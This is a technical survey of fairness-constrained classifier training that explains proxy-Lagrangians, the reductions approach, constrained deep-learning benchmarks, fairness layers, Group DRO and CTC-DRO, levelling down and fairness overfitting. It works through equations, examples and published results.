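Gradient descent cannot train a model directly on true error rates. A common solution is to replace them with a surrogate throughout the Lagrangian, but training then enforces a limit on the surrogate instead of the error rate. Cotter and colleagues noticed that only the model's updates require the surrogate. They treat training as a game in which one player chooses the model using the surrogate and the other chooses the multipliers using the true error rates.

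Write $g_0(\theta)$ for the training loss and $g_i(\theta)$ for the amount by which the model breaks limit $i$, measured with true errors. A negative $g_i$ means there is room to spare. Let $\tilde g_i(\theta)$ be a smooth surrogate for $g_i$, which they call a proxy. The model player minimises

$$\lambda_0\,g_0(\theta)+\sum_{i=1}^m\lambda_i\,\tilde g_i(\theta),$$

while the multiplier player maximises

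$$\sum_{i=1}^m\lambda_i\,g_i(\theta).$$

The multipliers are non-negative and, together with $\lambda_0$, sum to 1. The ratio $\lambda_i/\lambda_0$ corresponds to an ordinary multiplier. The multiplier player gains by moving weight from the loss to a limit that the classifier breaks, and does best by putting all the weight on the loss when the classifier is strictly within every limit.

Groups A and B from the cross-entropy examples have error rates of 10% and 30%, but their average cross-entropies differ by only 0.003. If the limit on the difference in cross-entropy is 0.05, the limit is met and an ordinary Lagrangian would lower the multiplier. The proxy-Lagrangian would raise the multiplier, because it uses the true error gap of 20 percentage points, which is 15 points over a 5-point limit.

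This arrangement also avoids the bias of gaps measured on mini-batches, because each limit concerns a signed difference between two particular groups, which a balanced batch estimates correctly on average. The multiplier adds up the results of many batches, so much of the noise cancels. By contrast, Cotter and colleagues point out that a penalty that applies only to broken limits requires the developer to know which limits are broken, which can take a pass through the entire dataset.

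### What the game guarantees

An ordinary Lagrangian is a zero-sum game because both players use the same function, so one player's gain is the other's loss. The proxy-Lagrangian is not zero-sum because the players use different functions. For example, if the model becomes more confident in a wrong prediction for group A, the surrogate gap can shrink while the true gap stays the same, so the model player gains but the multiplier player loses nothing.

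In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. No efficient method is known for finding one in general non-zero-sum games, so Cotter and colleagues settle for a weaker condition on the history of training. Under this condition, the model player could have gained at most a small amount $\varepsilon_\theta$ by using one fixed model throughout, and the multiplier player at most $\varepsilon_\lambda$ by following any fixed swapping rule, such as moving any weight on the loss to limit 3. The longer paper calls this a "semi-coarse correlated equilibrium".

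The swapping rules are what enforce the true limits. The method keeps the models from every round and draws from them at random, with probabilities proportional to the weight $\lambda_0$ on the loss in each round. If this mixture broke limit 3 by a wide margin, the multiplier player could have gained a lot by moving that weight to limit 3. If no such gain was available, the mixture must nearly meet the limit. In symbols, with $\bar\lambda_0$ as the average weight on the loss,

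$$\mathbb E[g_i]\le\frac{\varepsilon_\lambda}{\bar\lambda_0}\quad\text{for every limit } i,$$

$$\mathbb E[g_0]\le\min_{\theta:\,\tilde g_i(\theta)\le 0\text{ for all }i}g_0(\theta)+\frac{\varepsilon_\theta+\varepsilon_\lambda}{\bar\lambda_0}.$$

The mixture nearly meets the true limits, but the bound on its loss compares it only with models that meet the surrogate limits. If the surrogate is much stricter than the true limit, this is a weak guarantee of accuracy. Cotter and colleagues acknowledge that in theory the guarantee is no better than the one from using the surrogate for both players. They expect a benefit in practice, because more models meet the true limits than the surrogate limits.

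The possible gains $\varepsilon_\theta$ and $\varepsilon_\lambda$ shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds if the loss and the surrogates are convex. There is no such guarantee for a neural network trained by gradient descent.

### From thousands of models to a handful

A mixture of thousands of models would be impractical to use. Cotter and colleagues therefore save a sample of the models during training and choose new probabilities $p_t$ for them by solving a linear program:

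$$\min_p\sum_t p_t\,g_0(\theta_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_t p_t\,g_i(\theta_t)\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } i,\qquad p_t\ge0,\quad\sum_t p_t=1.$$

A best solution always exists at a corner of the allowed region. With $T$ saved models, at least $T$ of the conditions must hold exactly at a corner. The $m$ limits and the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1 account for at most $m+1$ of these, so at least $T-m-1$ probabilities must be zero. The mixture therefore needs at most $m+1$ models, and limits that do not hold exactly do not add to this maximum. Limiting every pairwise gap in both directions would require 4 limits and at most 5 models on Adult, but 36 limits and up to 37 models on UTKFace.

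Cotter and colleagues tested the method on Adult with linear models. They required the true positive rate of each of four groups (women, men, Black people and white people) to be at least 95% of the overall rate. They saved 100 models during training, and the linear program reduced each mixture in the table to three models. The last two columns give each group's true positive rate as a share of the overall rate.

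| Training method | Test error | Women | Black people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limits | 14.2% | 89.5% | 81.6% |
| Hinge surrogate for both players | 15.5% | 106% | 111% |
| Hinge for the model, true rates for the multipliers | 14.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

When the surrogate was used for both players, the model overshot the target and its error rate rose by 1.3 points. With true error rates for the multipliers, the model was as accurate as one trained without limits. It met every limit on the training data but narrowly missed two on the test data, because training had left no margin for chance differences between the two sets. In the FairDRO experiments, this method had the lowest DCA on CelebA and came close to FairDRO on Adult.

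Many organisations would not accept random decisions. Cotter and colleagues suggest combining the few remaining models by averaging or voting, but the guarantee does not cover the resulting classifier.

### Must the surrogate be an upper bound?

The published theorem assumes that each surrogate is at least as large as the quantity it replaces. Jung and colleagues object that the difference between two groups' cross-entropies does not meet this condition, as the example of groups A and B shows.

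Zhang and colleagues' trick of rewriting the gap as a sum does give a valid upper bound, but it creates a different problem. With $p$ as the probability that the model gives to a person's true label, the cross-entropy bound in one direction is

$$U_{BA}=\mathbb E_B[-\log_2 p]+\mathbb E_A[-\log_2(1-p)]-1.$$

Swapping the groups gives $U_{AB}$, the bound for the other direction. In the sum $U_{BA}+U_{AB}$, each group contributes the average of $-\log_2\left(p(1-p)\right)$, which is at least 2 because $p(1-p)$ is at most one quarter. The two bounds therefore add up to at least $2+2-2=2$, so at least one of them is 100 percentage points or more. If the permitted gap is below 100 points, no model can meet both surrogate limits. The bound on the loss then compares the mixture with an empty set of models, so it guarantees nothing. Using the hinge loss for both bounds gives the same result.

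Updating the multipliers with true error rates addresses part of the objection. The proof that the mixture meets the true limits uses only the multiplier player's objective, which contains no surrogate, so it holds even if the surrogate is not an upper bound. But the developer then loses the guarantees that the mixture is accurate and that $\bar\lambda_0$, the average weight on the loss, will not be tiny. With $\varepsilon_\lambda=0.005$, a $\bar\lambda_0$ of 0.5 keeps the excess gap below 1 point, but a $\bar\lambda_0$ of 0.01 allows 50 points. A poor surrogate can make $\bar\lambda_0$ this small, because the model may keep lowering the surrogate without correcting any decisions while the multiplier player moves ever more weight to the violated limit. A developer can detect this by checking $\bar\lambda_0$ after training.

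This objection does not apply to a minimum accuracy requirement, $e_a\le\kappa$ for each group, which Cotter and colleagues recommend when some groups are much harder to classify than others. Every group weight stays positive, and cross-entropy divided by ln 2 is a valid upper bound on the error rate. The surrogate limit is still strict, since an error ceiling of 20% requires an average cross-entropy below 0.139, but a model can meet it if the task is easy enough. Cotter and colleagues also describe a "not worse off" limit, which requires each group's accuracy to be at least as high as it was under the classifier being replaced. Adding this to a limit on the gap would prevent a model from closing the gap simply by making more errors in the better-served group.

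### Turning constraints into weighted classification

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) uses the true error rates for both players by leaving the difficult step to an existing training program. For any fixed multipliers, the Lagrangian is a sum of losses, one for each person's prediction, so minimising it is an ordinary two-class problem in which some people count more than others.

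Suppose there are two groups and two classes, and all four combinations are equally common. Group A's accuracy on true positives is too far above the overall accuracy, and the limit on that difference has a multiplier $\lambda$. For true positives, a negative prediction costs 1. A positive prediction costs $2\lambda$ in group A and $-2\lambda$ in group B. The training program receives the cheaper prediction as the label and the difference in cost as the weight:

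| $\lambda$ | True positives in group A | True positives in group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Positive, weight 1 | Positive, weight 1 |
| 0.1 | Positive, weight 0.8 | Positive, weight 1.2 |
| 0.6 | Negative, weight 0.2 | Positive, weight 2.2 |

At $\lambda=0.6$, the method reverses the labels of group A's true positives. For the 0-1 loss, this is the same as giving them a weight of −0.2. For cross-entropy, reversing the labels is safer than using a negative weight because the loss on a reversed label cannot fall below zero.

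After each round, the method raises the multipliers of broken limits exponentially, subject to a cap $B$ on their total. The final classifier is a random mixture of the models from all the rounds. If the method stops at precision $\nu$ and the training program solves every weighted problem exactly, the mixture comes within $2\nu$ of the lowest possible error and breaks no limit by more than $(1+2\nu)/B$, apart from sampling error. Real training programs also use surrogates. For example, Agarwal and colleagues used logistic regression and decision trees, which do not minimise the weighted error count exactly.

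The main cost is repeated training. Each round trains one model for the current multipliers and another to check whether the method can stop. For equalised odds with $m$ groups, the method needs at most

$$\frac{16B^2\ln(4m+1)}{\nu^2}$$

rounds. With two groups, $B=20$ and $\nu=0.01$, the guarantee allows an excess gap of about 5 points and the limit is 140 million rounds. This is a worst case, and the method stops as soon as its check succeeds, but even a few dozen rounds would be expensive for a large neural network.

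A developer who wants a single model can try a grid of multipliers instead. For equalised odds, the grid has two dimensions with two groups but six with four groups, and even ten values per dimension would then mean training a million models.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on the Adult and COMPAS datasets, data on law students, and Dutch census records. It generally matched or beat methods that reweight the data, change labels or adjust a finished model's decisions. Adjusting the decisions left no statistically detectable disparity but sometimes produced more errors, and it requires knowing each person's group when the classifier is in use. Most methods could remove much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, although the error rate rose more on the Dutch data.

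### A benchmark for neural networks

Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, compared newer algorithms for training under constraints. They constrained differences in cross-entropy, so the benchmark does not test multipliers based on true error rates. They also note that no existing algorithm is guaranteed to converge when the network is neither convex nor smooth and the constraints must be estimated from samples.

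They tested four constrained algorithms:

- The augmented Lagrangian method (ALM) adds a penalty on the squared violation to the ordinary Lagrangian.
- SSL-ALM also keeps the parameters close to a running average of their past values.
- Stochastic Ghost solves a small optimisation problem on several batches of random size and combines the answers so that their biases cancel.
- The switching subgradient method lowers the loss while the limit holds on the current batch and lowers the violation when it does not.

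ALM and SSL-ALM estimate the violation on one sample and its gradient on another, which avoids the bias of a squared penalty. If both estimates came from the same sample, their chance errors would be correlated and their product would be wrong on average.

The first task was to predict whether each of 17,917 people in Oklahoma earned more than $50,000, with white and non-white people as the groups. The researchers trained a small network ten times with each method and allowed a cross-entropy difference of 0.005. One of their fairness measures is proportional to DCA when there are two groups and two classes, so the table shows how DCA changed relative to ordinary training.

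| Training method | Test error | Change in DCA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 20.9% | – |
| Fixed penalty | 21.1% | −9% |
| Switching subgradient | 21.2% | +8% |
| SSL-ALM | 22.3% | −30% |
| Stochastic Ghost | 23.9% | −21% |
| ALM | 24.4% | −26% |

SSL-ALM offered the best compromise, cutting DCA by nearly a third while lowering accuracy by 1.4 points. Stochastic Ghost's results varied too much between runs to rank it reliably.

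The switching method met the cross-entropy limit more closely than any other, yet its DCA was no better than with ordinary training. Plots by Kliachkin and colleagues show that it met the limit but failed to reduce the loss properly, which does not fit their suggestion that it favoured the loss over the limit. A likelier explanation is that the model's predicted probabilities clustered near the middle for everyone, which made the groups' cross-entropies similar but left their error rates different.

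The benchmark also shows how hard a fixed penalty can be to tune. On the Oklahoma validation data, raising the penalty's strength from 2 to 4 cut the average violation from 0.012 to 0.001 but raised the loss from 0.42 to 0.68, close to the 0.69 of a model that gives everyone a probability of one half. In a second task, with five marital-status groups in Virginia, SSL-ALM met the limits almost perfectly at all four settings tested, with losses between 0.530 and 0.542. A well-chosen penalty met them about as well with a lower loss of 0.512. The constrained method was therefore easier to tune but did not produce a better model than a carefully tuned penalty.

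### Enforcing fairness inside each batch

*Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar, 2026) builds the limit into the network. A "fairness layer" replaces the scores for a batch with the closest scores that meet the limit. Training passes gradients through this layer, so the rest of the network learns to work with the adjustment. The layer remains in place after training.

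When there are two groups and a limit on the difference between their average scores, the adjustment shifts every score in a group by the same amount. Suppose a batch contains eight people from group A with an average score of 1 and two from group B with an average of 0. If the averages must be equal, the closest solution lowers group A's scores by 0.2 and raises group B's by 0.8, so both averages become 0.8. If the batch instead had two people from group A and eight from group B, with the same starting averages, both would become 0.2. A person's final score therefore depends on who else is in the batch.

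This example also shows that equality in every batch does not guarantee equality overall. Across the two batches, group A averages 0.68 and group B averages 0.32, a gap of 0.36. Troxell and colleagues prove that if every batch meets a limit of $\epsilon$, the overall gap is at most

$$\epsilon+\Delta_p R\left(\frac1{\bar p}+\frac1{1-\bar p}\right),$$

where $\bar p$ is one group's overall share, $\Delta_p$ is the largest difference between that share and its share of any batch, and $R$ is the largest group average in absolute value. If every batch has the same mix of groups, $\Delta_p$ is zero and the limit holds for the whole dataset.

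Even then, small batches make the limit stricter than necessary. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a batch contains ten people from each group, chance alone produces an average gap of 0.36 when the true gap is zero. The layer would needlessly shift each group's scores by 0.18 on average to remove that gap.

For small batches, Troxell and colleagues replace the strict limit with a multiplier that carries over from one batch to the next while the model is in use. The multiplier rises after a batch with too large a gap and falls after one with a small gap. They prove that the average gap per batch, weighted by batch size, eventually falls to $\epsilon$ or below. They write that this average equals the overall gap when the mix of groups is stable, but it is an upper bound on the overall gap, because gaps in opposite directions cancel in the overall gap but not in the average.

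In tests on face photographs with five network designs, models with the layer were 0.3 to 4.3 points more accurate than ordinary models whose scores were adjusted after training. Models trained with a penalty were only 50% to 55% accurate, but the researchers had chosen very strong penalties to meet extremely tight limits, so this is little evidence of how moderate penalties would perform.

The guarantee covers average scores, not decisions, so two groups can have the same average score but very different selection rates, as in the earlier example with ten applicants in each group. Troxell and colleagues explain that counting decisions would make the layer's optimisation problem non-convex and non-differentiable. The layer can also compare average scores within each true class, but this requires the true labels, which are available in training but not when the model makes a new prediction.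 The layer therefore cannot guarantee equal accuracy for the people it is used on.

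## When does minimax training miss its target?

Developers use minimax training either to lower the error rate of the worst-served group or to give all groups the same error rate. Group DRO is meant for the first aim and FairDRO for the second, and a model can do well on one while failing on the other. Training can miss both aims if the group losses are a poor guide to which group has the highest error rate, or if they fall to zero on the training data while the model still makes many errors on new data.

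### Lowering the worst error or making errors equal

The table compares an ordinary model with three alternatives.

| Model | Error rate, A | Error rate, B | Highest error rate | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 10% | 30% | 30% | 20 points |
| 1 | 5% | 27% | 27% | 22 points |
| 2 | 18% | 26% | 26% | 8 points |
| 3 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0 |

Model 1 is better than the ordinary model for both groups, but the gap widens because group A gains more. Model 3 closes the gap without improving accuracy for either group. A developer who minimises the highest error rate would choose model 2, and one who requires equal error rates would choose model 3.

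Similar patterns occur in practice. In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) trained speech recognisers on sets of six languages, with each language as a group. They measured the character error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra characters divided by the length of the correct transcript. In one set, Group DRO lowered the highest rate from 24.0% to 21.8%, but the lowest rate also fell, from 5.9% to 3.8%, so the gap between them stayed at 18 points. In another set, the highest rate barely moved (34.2% to 34.0%), and the gap shrank from 31.7 to 24.2 points because the recogniser got worse at the easier languages. Its error rate for Norwegian Nynorsk, the best-served language, rose from 2.5% to 9.8%.

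Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) argue in *Minimax Group Fairness* for minimising the highest group error rate. If the lowest achievable maximum is 26%, a model with equal error rates must have an error rate of at least 26% in every group. No group exceeds 26% under the minimax model, so every group does at least as well as under any equal-error model. They point out that a developer could produce the best equal-error model by finding the minimax model and then adding errors to every group below the maximum.

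Their algorithm resembles the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues. In each round, it trains a model on the weighted groups, then multiplies each group's nonnegative weight by a factor that grows with the group's error. The result is a random mixture of the models from all the rounds. If every weighted problem is solved exactly, the mixture's highest group error rate is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum after $\ln m/(2\varepsilon^2)$ rounds, where $m$ is the number of groups. For four groups and an $\varepsilon$ of one percentage point, that is about 6,900 rounds.

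On COMPAS, with groups defined by both race and sex, the minimax model had group error rates between about 29.5% and 32.5% on the training data. A model trained for equal errors did worse for every group, with rates of 38% to 39%. This gap probably overstates the harm of requiring equality, because adding errors to the minimax model's better-served groups should have equalised the rates at about 32.5%. That suggests the equal-error method failed to find the best solution. A second comparison used linear regression, where the weighted problems have exact solutions, to predict bicycle hire in Seoul with the seasons as groups. Moving from the minimax model to the equal-error one raised the error for winter and autumn to the maximum group error and left the other seasons unchanged.

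Minimising the highest group error and equalising accuracy often lead to similar models when there are only two groups. If one group's error can be lowered only by raising the other's, the highest error is usually lowest when the two error rates are equal. The two aims lead to different models when one group stays harder to classify however much weight it gets, or when there are more than two groups, since minimax training generally equalises error only among the worst two or so.

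The case for equality is stronger when people compete with one another. Suppose an employer's program recognises 90% of qualified applicants in group A and 70% in group B, and the groups are the same size. A better program raises these rates to 96% and 76%. If the number of jobs is fixed, group B gains little, because its share of the recognised applicants rises only from 43.8% to 44.2%. In medical screening, by contrast, detecting one patient's illness does not make another patient worse off, so a gain for both groups is worth having even if the gap remains.

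Minimax training also does not close any gap that remains once the highest error rate is as low as the data and the model allow. If group B's error rate is high because the developer collected few examples from that group, the training cannot make up for the shortage. A developer who looks only at the highest rate might think 26% is unavoidable, but a rate of 10% for another group would suggest that better data could help.

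### Levelling down

Levelling down means closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping anyone else. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, explain why fairness methods often do this. A requirement of equal error rates does not fix what the common rate should be, and developers usually choose the most accurate model that meets the requirement. Meeting it with the least loss of accuracy means changing the predictions the model is least sure about, in both groups.

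Their example is a program that predicts who will develop lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Suppose, for illustration, that each group contains 100 future cancer patients, and the program identifies 90 of the white patients and 70 of the Black patients. The developer raises the second figure to 80 by relabelling uncertain "low risk" Black patients as "high risk". Raising it further would mean flagging Black patients whose predicted risk is very low, which would cause many false alarms. The developer instead relabels as "low risk" 20 white patients whose predicted risk is just over 50%. About ten of them will develop cancer and ten will not, so the program misses ten more cancers but raises ten fewer false alarms, and overall accuracy hardly changes. The program now identifies 80 future cancer patients in each group, but the last step has not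 helped any Black patient.

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran a standard example of the reductions method from Fairlearn, a popular fairness toolkit, on the Adult data. For each of three fairness criteria, the toolkit improved the relevant rate for the disadvantaged group and worsened it for the other. An example from IBM's toolkit had the same effect on German credit data. Losses to the better-served group can be justified if the other group's gains depend on them, so these results alone do not show how much of the loss was avoidable. They do show why a developer should publish each group's rate as well as the gap between them. The gap alone made FairDRO's result on Adult look better than it was.

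Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend replacing equality with a minimum acceptable rate for every group, similar to the accuracy floor that Cotter and colleagues describe. In the cancer example, the developer might require the program to identify at least 80% of future patients in each group. Meeting this requirement would not involve missing more white patients, although the program would still produce extra false alarms among Black patients. The developer has to choose the minimum, and a low one may permit a large gap between groups.

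### When group losses are not comparable

Group DRO gives more weight to groups with higher losses. This helps the worst-served group only if a higher loss means worse performance, which is often untrue in speech recognition.

Many speech recognisers use a loss called connectionist temporal classification, or CTC. The model divides a recording into short frames and predicts a character or a blank for each one. Many frame-by-frame sequences collapse to the same transcript, for example when repeated characters are merged. The CTC loss is minus the logarithm of the total probability of the sequences that give the correct transcript. Each sequence's probability is a product with one factor per frame, so longer recordings usually have higher losses. If each second of audio multiplied the total probability by 0.9, a five-second recording would have a loss of 0.53 and a ten-second one a loss of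 1.05, even if the model transcribed both perfectly.

Bartelds and colleagues found that Group DRO gave Spanish a larger weight because many of its recordings were long, even though Spanish was among the languages the model transcribed best. Languages also differ in how far training can reduce their loss. A language with noisy recordings may keep a high loss no matter how much weight it gets.

The usual Group DRO update makes such differences worse over time:

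$$q_a \leftarrow \frac{q_a\,e^{\eta L_a}}{\sum_b q_b\,e^{\eta L_b}}.$$

Suppose two groups start with equal weights, and their losses stay at 3 and 2. With a step size $\eta$ of 0.01, the first group has 99.3% of the weight after 500 updates. The second group then has almost no influence on the model, even if it is the one that could still improve.

Counting errors, as FairDRO does, would put all the groups on the same scale, but the lowest achievable error rate could still differ between groups. Suppose 20% of the labels in one group are wrong at random, compared with 5% in another. Even a perfect classifier would appear to have error rates of 20% and 5%. Group DRO would focus on the first group without being able to reduce its error rate, and FairDRO could close the apparent gap only by adding errors to the second.

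### The two repairs in CTC-DRO

Bartelds and colleagues tested Group DRO on two pretrained speech models, MMS and XLS-R, with five sets of six languages. They had one hour of training audio per language, and repeated the experiment on two of the sets with more. In seven of the 14 resulting comparisons, Group DRO made the highest character error rate worse than ordinary training did, and it raised the average rate in all 14. The worst case was MMS on the second set with the additional data, where the error rate for Cantonese rose from 66.9% to 105.4%. (The rate can exceed 100% because it counts extra characters.)

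CTC-DRO makes two changes to Group DRO. First, it compares the languages on equal amounts of audio. Each batch contains about 50 seconds from a single language, and the method sums the losses in the batch instead of averaging them over recordings. It updates the weights only after every language has supplied at least one batch. Dividing each loss by the length of the recording or transcript did not solve the problem.

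The second change slows the growth of weights that are already large:

$$q_a \leftarrow \frac{q_a\,e^{\eta L_a/(q_a+\alpha)}}{\sum_b q_b\,e^{\eta L_b/(q_b+\alpha)}}.$$

If the losses stay constant, the weights settle where $L_a/(q_a+\alpha)$ is the same for every group. Since the weights sum to 1, this gives

$$q_a = \frac{L_a(1+m\alpha)}{\sum_b L_b}-\alpha,$$

as long as none of the results is negative. For losses of 3 and 2, the weights are 0.62 and 0.38 when $\alpha$ is 0.1, and 0.8 and 0.2 when it is 1. At $\alpha=2$ and above, all the weight goes to the first group, as in Group DRO. A misleading loss can therefore still distort the weights, but with a small $\alpha$ it can't take all the weight away from the other languages.

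The researchers removed each change in turn on the fifth set. The table shows character error rates.

| Training method | Highest, MMS | Average, MMS | Highest, XLS-R | Average, XLS-R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 90.0% | 26.0% | 114.8% | 29.9% |
| Group DRO | 62.2% | 29.2% | 92.9% | 36.8% |
| CTC-DRO | 57.5% | 24.3% | 71.5% | 23.8% |
| CTC-DRO without length matching | 84.6% | 29.5% | 115.2% | 50.6% |
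| CTC-DRO without smoothing | 102.1% | 97.9% | 194.2% | 61.4% |

Length matching and smoothing both matter, and removing smoothing hurts performance more. But the version without smoothing did far worse than Group DRO, which has no smoothing either. This is probably because a loss summed over 50 seconds of audio is much larger than an average loss, so the unsmoothed weights change much faster. The ablation therefore shows that length matching needs smoothing, but it may overstate how much smoothing would improve ordinary Group DRO.

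In all 14 comparisons, the highest error rate for any language was lower with CTC-DRO than with ordinary training or Group DRO. CTC-DRO also had the lowest average error rate in 13 of them. It reduced the Cantonese error rate to 48.1% in the case where Group DRO had raised it to 105.4%. Its largest improvement over ordinary training was 47%, on the same languages with XLS-R. Some languages still did worse, such as Western Mari in the fourth set, where the MMS error rate rose from 14.8% to 17.7%.

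The comparison with ordinary training slightly favours CTC-DRO. For CTC-DRO and Group DRO, the researchers kept the version of each model that most improved the worst language on development data, while for ordinary training they kept the version with the lowest loss. Most results also come from a single training run, with ten minutes of test audio per language. The evidence that CTC-DRO beats Group DRO is stronger, because the researchers chose the versions of both in the same way and the differences are large.

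### When the training losses vanish

Once a large network fits its training data almost perfectly, the gradient for each case is close to zero, so neither group weights nor a gap penalty has much effect.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues demonstrated this in an early study of Group DRO, *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). One of their tasks was to recognise blond hair in CelebA photographs, with a group for each combination of hair colour and sex. The smallest group, blond men, had 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs. They compared models trained to convergence under standard settings with models prevented from fitting the training data perfectly, either by a strong penalty on large parameter values or by stopping training early.

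| Training method | Worst group, training accuracy | Worst group, test accuracy | Average test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, standard settings | 99.9% | 41.1% | 94.8% |
| Group DRO, standard settings | 100.0% | 41.1% | 94.7% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 40.4% | 37.8% | 95.8% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 93.4% | 86.7% | 93.5% |
| Ordinary, early stopping | 14.2% | 25.0% | 94.6% |
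| Group DRO, early stopping | 85.1% | 88.3% | 91.8% |

Under standard settings, Group DRO made no difference to the worst group's test accuracy. When a model cannot fit all the training data, the group weights influence where it makes errors. In that case, ordinary training left the smallest groups with low accuracy, while Group DRO raised their accuracy but lowered the average by one to three points.

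Even under standard settings, Group DRO raised the worst group's test accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9% on photographs of birds against misleading backgrounds. Where it did fail, the best remedy varied. A strong parameter penalty did not help a language model that judged whether two sentences agreed, but early stopping raised its worst-group accuracy under Group DRO from 66.4% to 77.7%.

Sagawa and colleagues also adjusted their method for small groups, which usually lose more accuracy between training and testing. In the bird experiment with a strong penalty, the smallest group lost 15.4 points and the largest lost 1.0. The adjusted method adds $C/\sqrt{n_a}$ to each group's training loss before choosing the worst group, where $n_a$ is the group's size and the developer sets $C$. With $C=1$, it adds 0.13 to the loss of a group of 56 cases and 0.01 to the loss of a group of 5,000. The small group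 can therefore keep a high weight after its training loss has fallen.

FairDRO is vulnerable to the same problem. Its weights depend on training errors, which can reach zero in every group while the cross-entropies are still positive. The formula for the weights is then undefined. Counting errors on held-out data would make the weights informative again, but they would still apply to training cases that the model already fits, so the developer would also need stronger regularisation.

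Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a related problem in computer vision. Dominik Zietlow and colleagues examined published methods for equalising error rates and found that none measured those rates on held-out data. Most narrowed the gap between groups on new data by identifying fewer true positives in every group.

### Fairness that does not carry over to new data

A gap can reopen on new data even when the training loss is well above zero. In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) fitted neural networks to COMPAS using ordinary training and three fairness penalties. With every method, the gap in positive predictions between men and women was larger on test data than on training data, particularly when there were few training cases. Some penalties reduced the difference between the test and training gaps, while others made it up to twice as large as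 under ordinary training.

Part of the difference comes from how they measured it. They define the test gap as the average gap over new samples of the same size as the training set. A gap measured on a small sample overestimates the true gap on average, so even a model with no true gap would show some "fairness overfitting" if training had pushed its measured training gap to zero.

Laakom and colleagues also derive upper limits on the difference. For the gap in positive predictions, the limit grows with how much the model depends on the particular training cases, and with

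$$\frac{1}{n_0+2}+\frac{1}{n_1+2},$$

where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the sizes of the two groups. Suppose there are 1,000 training cases. If 900 belong to one group and 100 to the other, this quantity is 2.7 times as large as with 500 in each. For equalised odds, the limit depends on the smallest combination of class and group. The same is likely to apply to DCA, which also compares groups within each class. Diana and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the highest error rate, since their limit on how much it can rise on new data depends mainly on the smallest group.

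This theory led Laakom and colleagues to draw half of each batch from each group. The table shows the gaps between men and women on COMPAS test data.

| Penalty | Training cases | Ordinary batches | Balanced batches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference in average predictions | 250 | 5.6 points | 4.2 points |
| | 2,500 | 2.6 points | 0.3 points |
| Statistical dependence (HSIC) | 250 | 10.1 points | 5.9 points |
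| | 2,500 | 9.8 points | 0.8 points |

A third penalty, Prejudice Remover, improved much less, from 13.6 to 12.6 points with 2,500 cases.

These are large improvements for such a simple change, but the theory does not fully explain them. Balancing the batches doesn't change $n_0$ and $n_1$, the number of people from each group in the training set. The benefit was also greatest with the most training data, where overfitting should matter least. Balanced batches more likely help by giving the penalty a more reliable estimate of the gap. The experiments also measured the gap in positive predictions rather than accuracy, and a model that gives everyone the same prediction has no such gap. Developers who already use balanced batches, as Jung and colleagues did, can't expect the same gain.

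### Group weights on ordinary mini-batches

Group weights can be unstable even when the losses are comparable. In the speech experiments, Group DRO's weights swung between almost 0 and almost 1, and for long periods nearly all the weight was on one language. FairDRO's smoothing limits such swings, but it requires first counting errors over the whole training set. Several newer methods are designed to keep the weights stable without this extra pass.

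One way is to remove the second player. Xu and Dolatabadi (2025), in *A Flexible Fairness Framework with Surrogate Loss Reweighting for Addressing Sociodemographic Disparities*, replace each person's loss $\ell$ with

$$\frac{(1+\ell)^{1+\beta}}{1+\beta},$$

which multiplies that person's gradient by $(1+\ell)^\beta$. With $\beta=2$, someone with a loss of 2.3 counts nine times as much as someone with a loss of 0.1. The developer can also choose a different $\beta$ for each group. Each person's weight depends only on their own loss, so the gradient from a balanced mini-batch is unbiased. But a very large $\beta$ makes the training focus on the individual with the highest loss, who may simply have the wrong label, instead of the worst-served group.

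Xu and Dolatabadi report that, on Adult and COMPAS, this method gave higher average accuracy than either ordinary or minimax training, with worst-group accuracy between the two. On Adult, they compared people with and without a doctorate, but only 181 people in the test set had one. At an error rate of 20%, that group's measured accuracy has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so small differences between the methods may be due to chance.

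In *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs*, Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues (2025) keep the second player but fit it into ordinary training. They point out that many existing methods need each group's exact loss, which requires a pass over the whole group, and use simple gradient steps instead of Adam, a widely used optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. Their method, ALSO, updates the model with Adam and adjusts the group weights after every mini-batch. Each gradient uses group weights set before the current batch, so the batch cannot influence the weights applied to it.

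To stop the weights from collapsing onto one group, ALSO subtracts a penalty of $\lambda$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the weights have moved from their starting values. If the starting weights are equal and the losses stay constant, the best weights are

$$q_a=\frac{e^{L_a/\lambda}}{\sum_b e^{L_b/\lambda}}.$$

For losses of 0.6 and 0.4, this gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12 when $\lambda=0.1$, and 0.55 and 0.45 when $\lambda=1$. Unlike FairDRO's unsmoothed weights, these weights approach equality as the losses become equal. *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) shows the same effect in a speech model whose "groups" are four versions of the training task. All the weight went to the hardest version until the penalty was added, which kept some weight on the others.

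*STaR-DRO* (2026) protects the easier groups differently, by giving extra emphasis, up to a fixed limit, only to groups whose weight is above the equal share. The other groups keep their normal influence.

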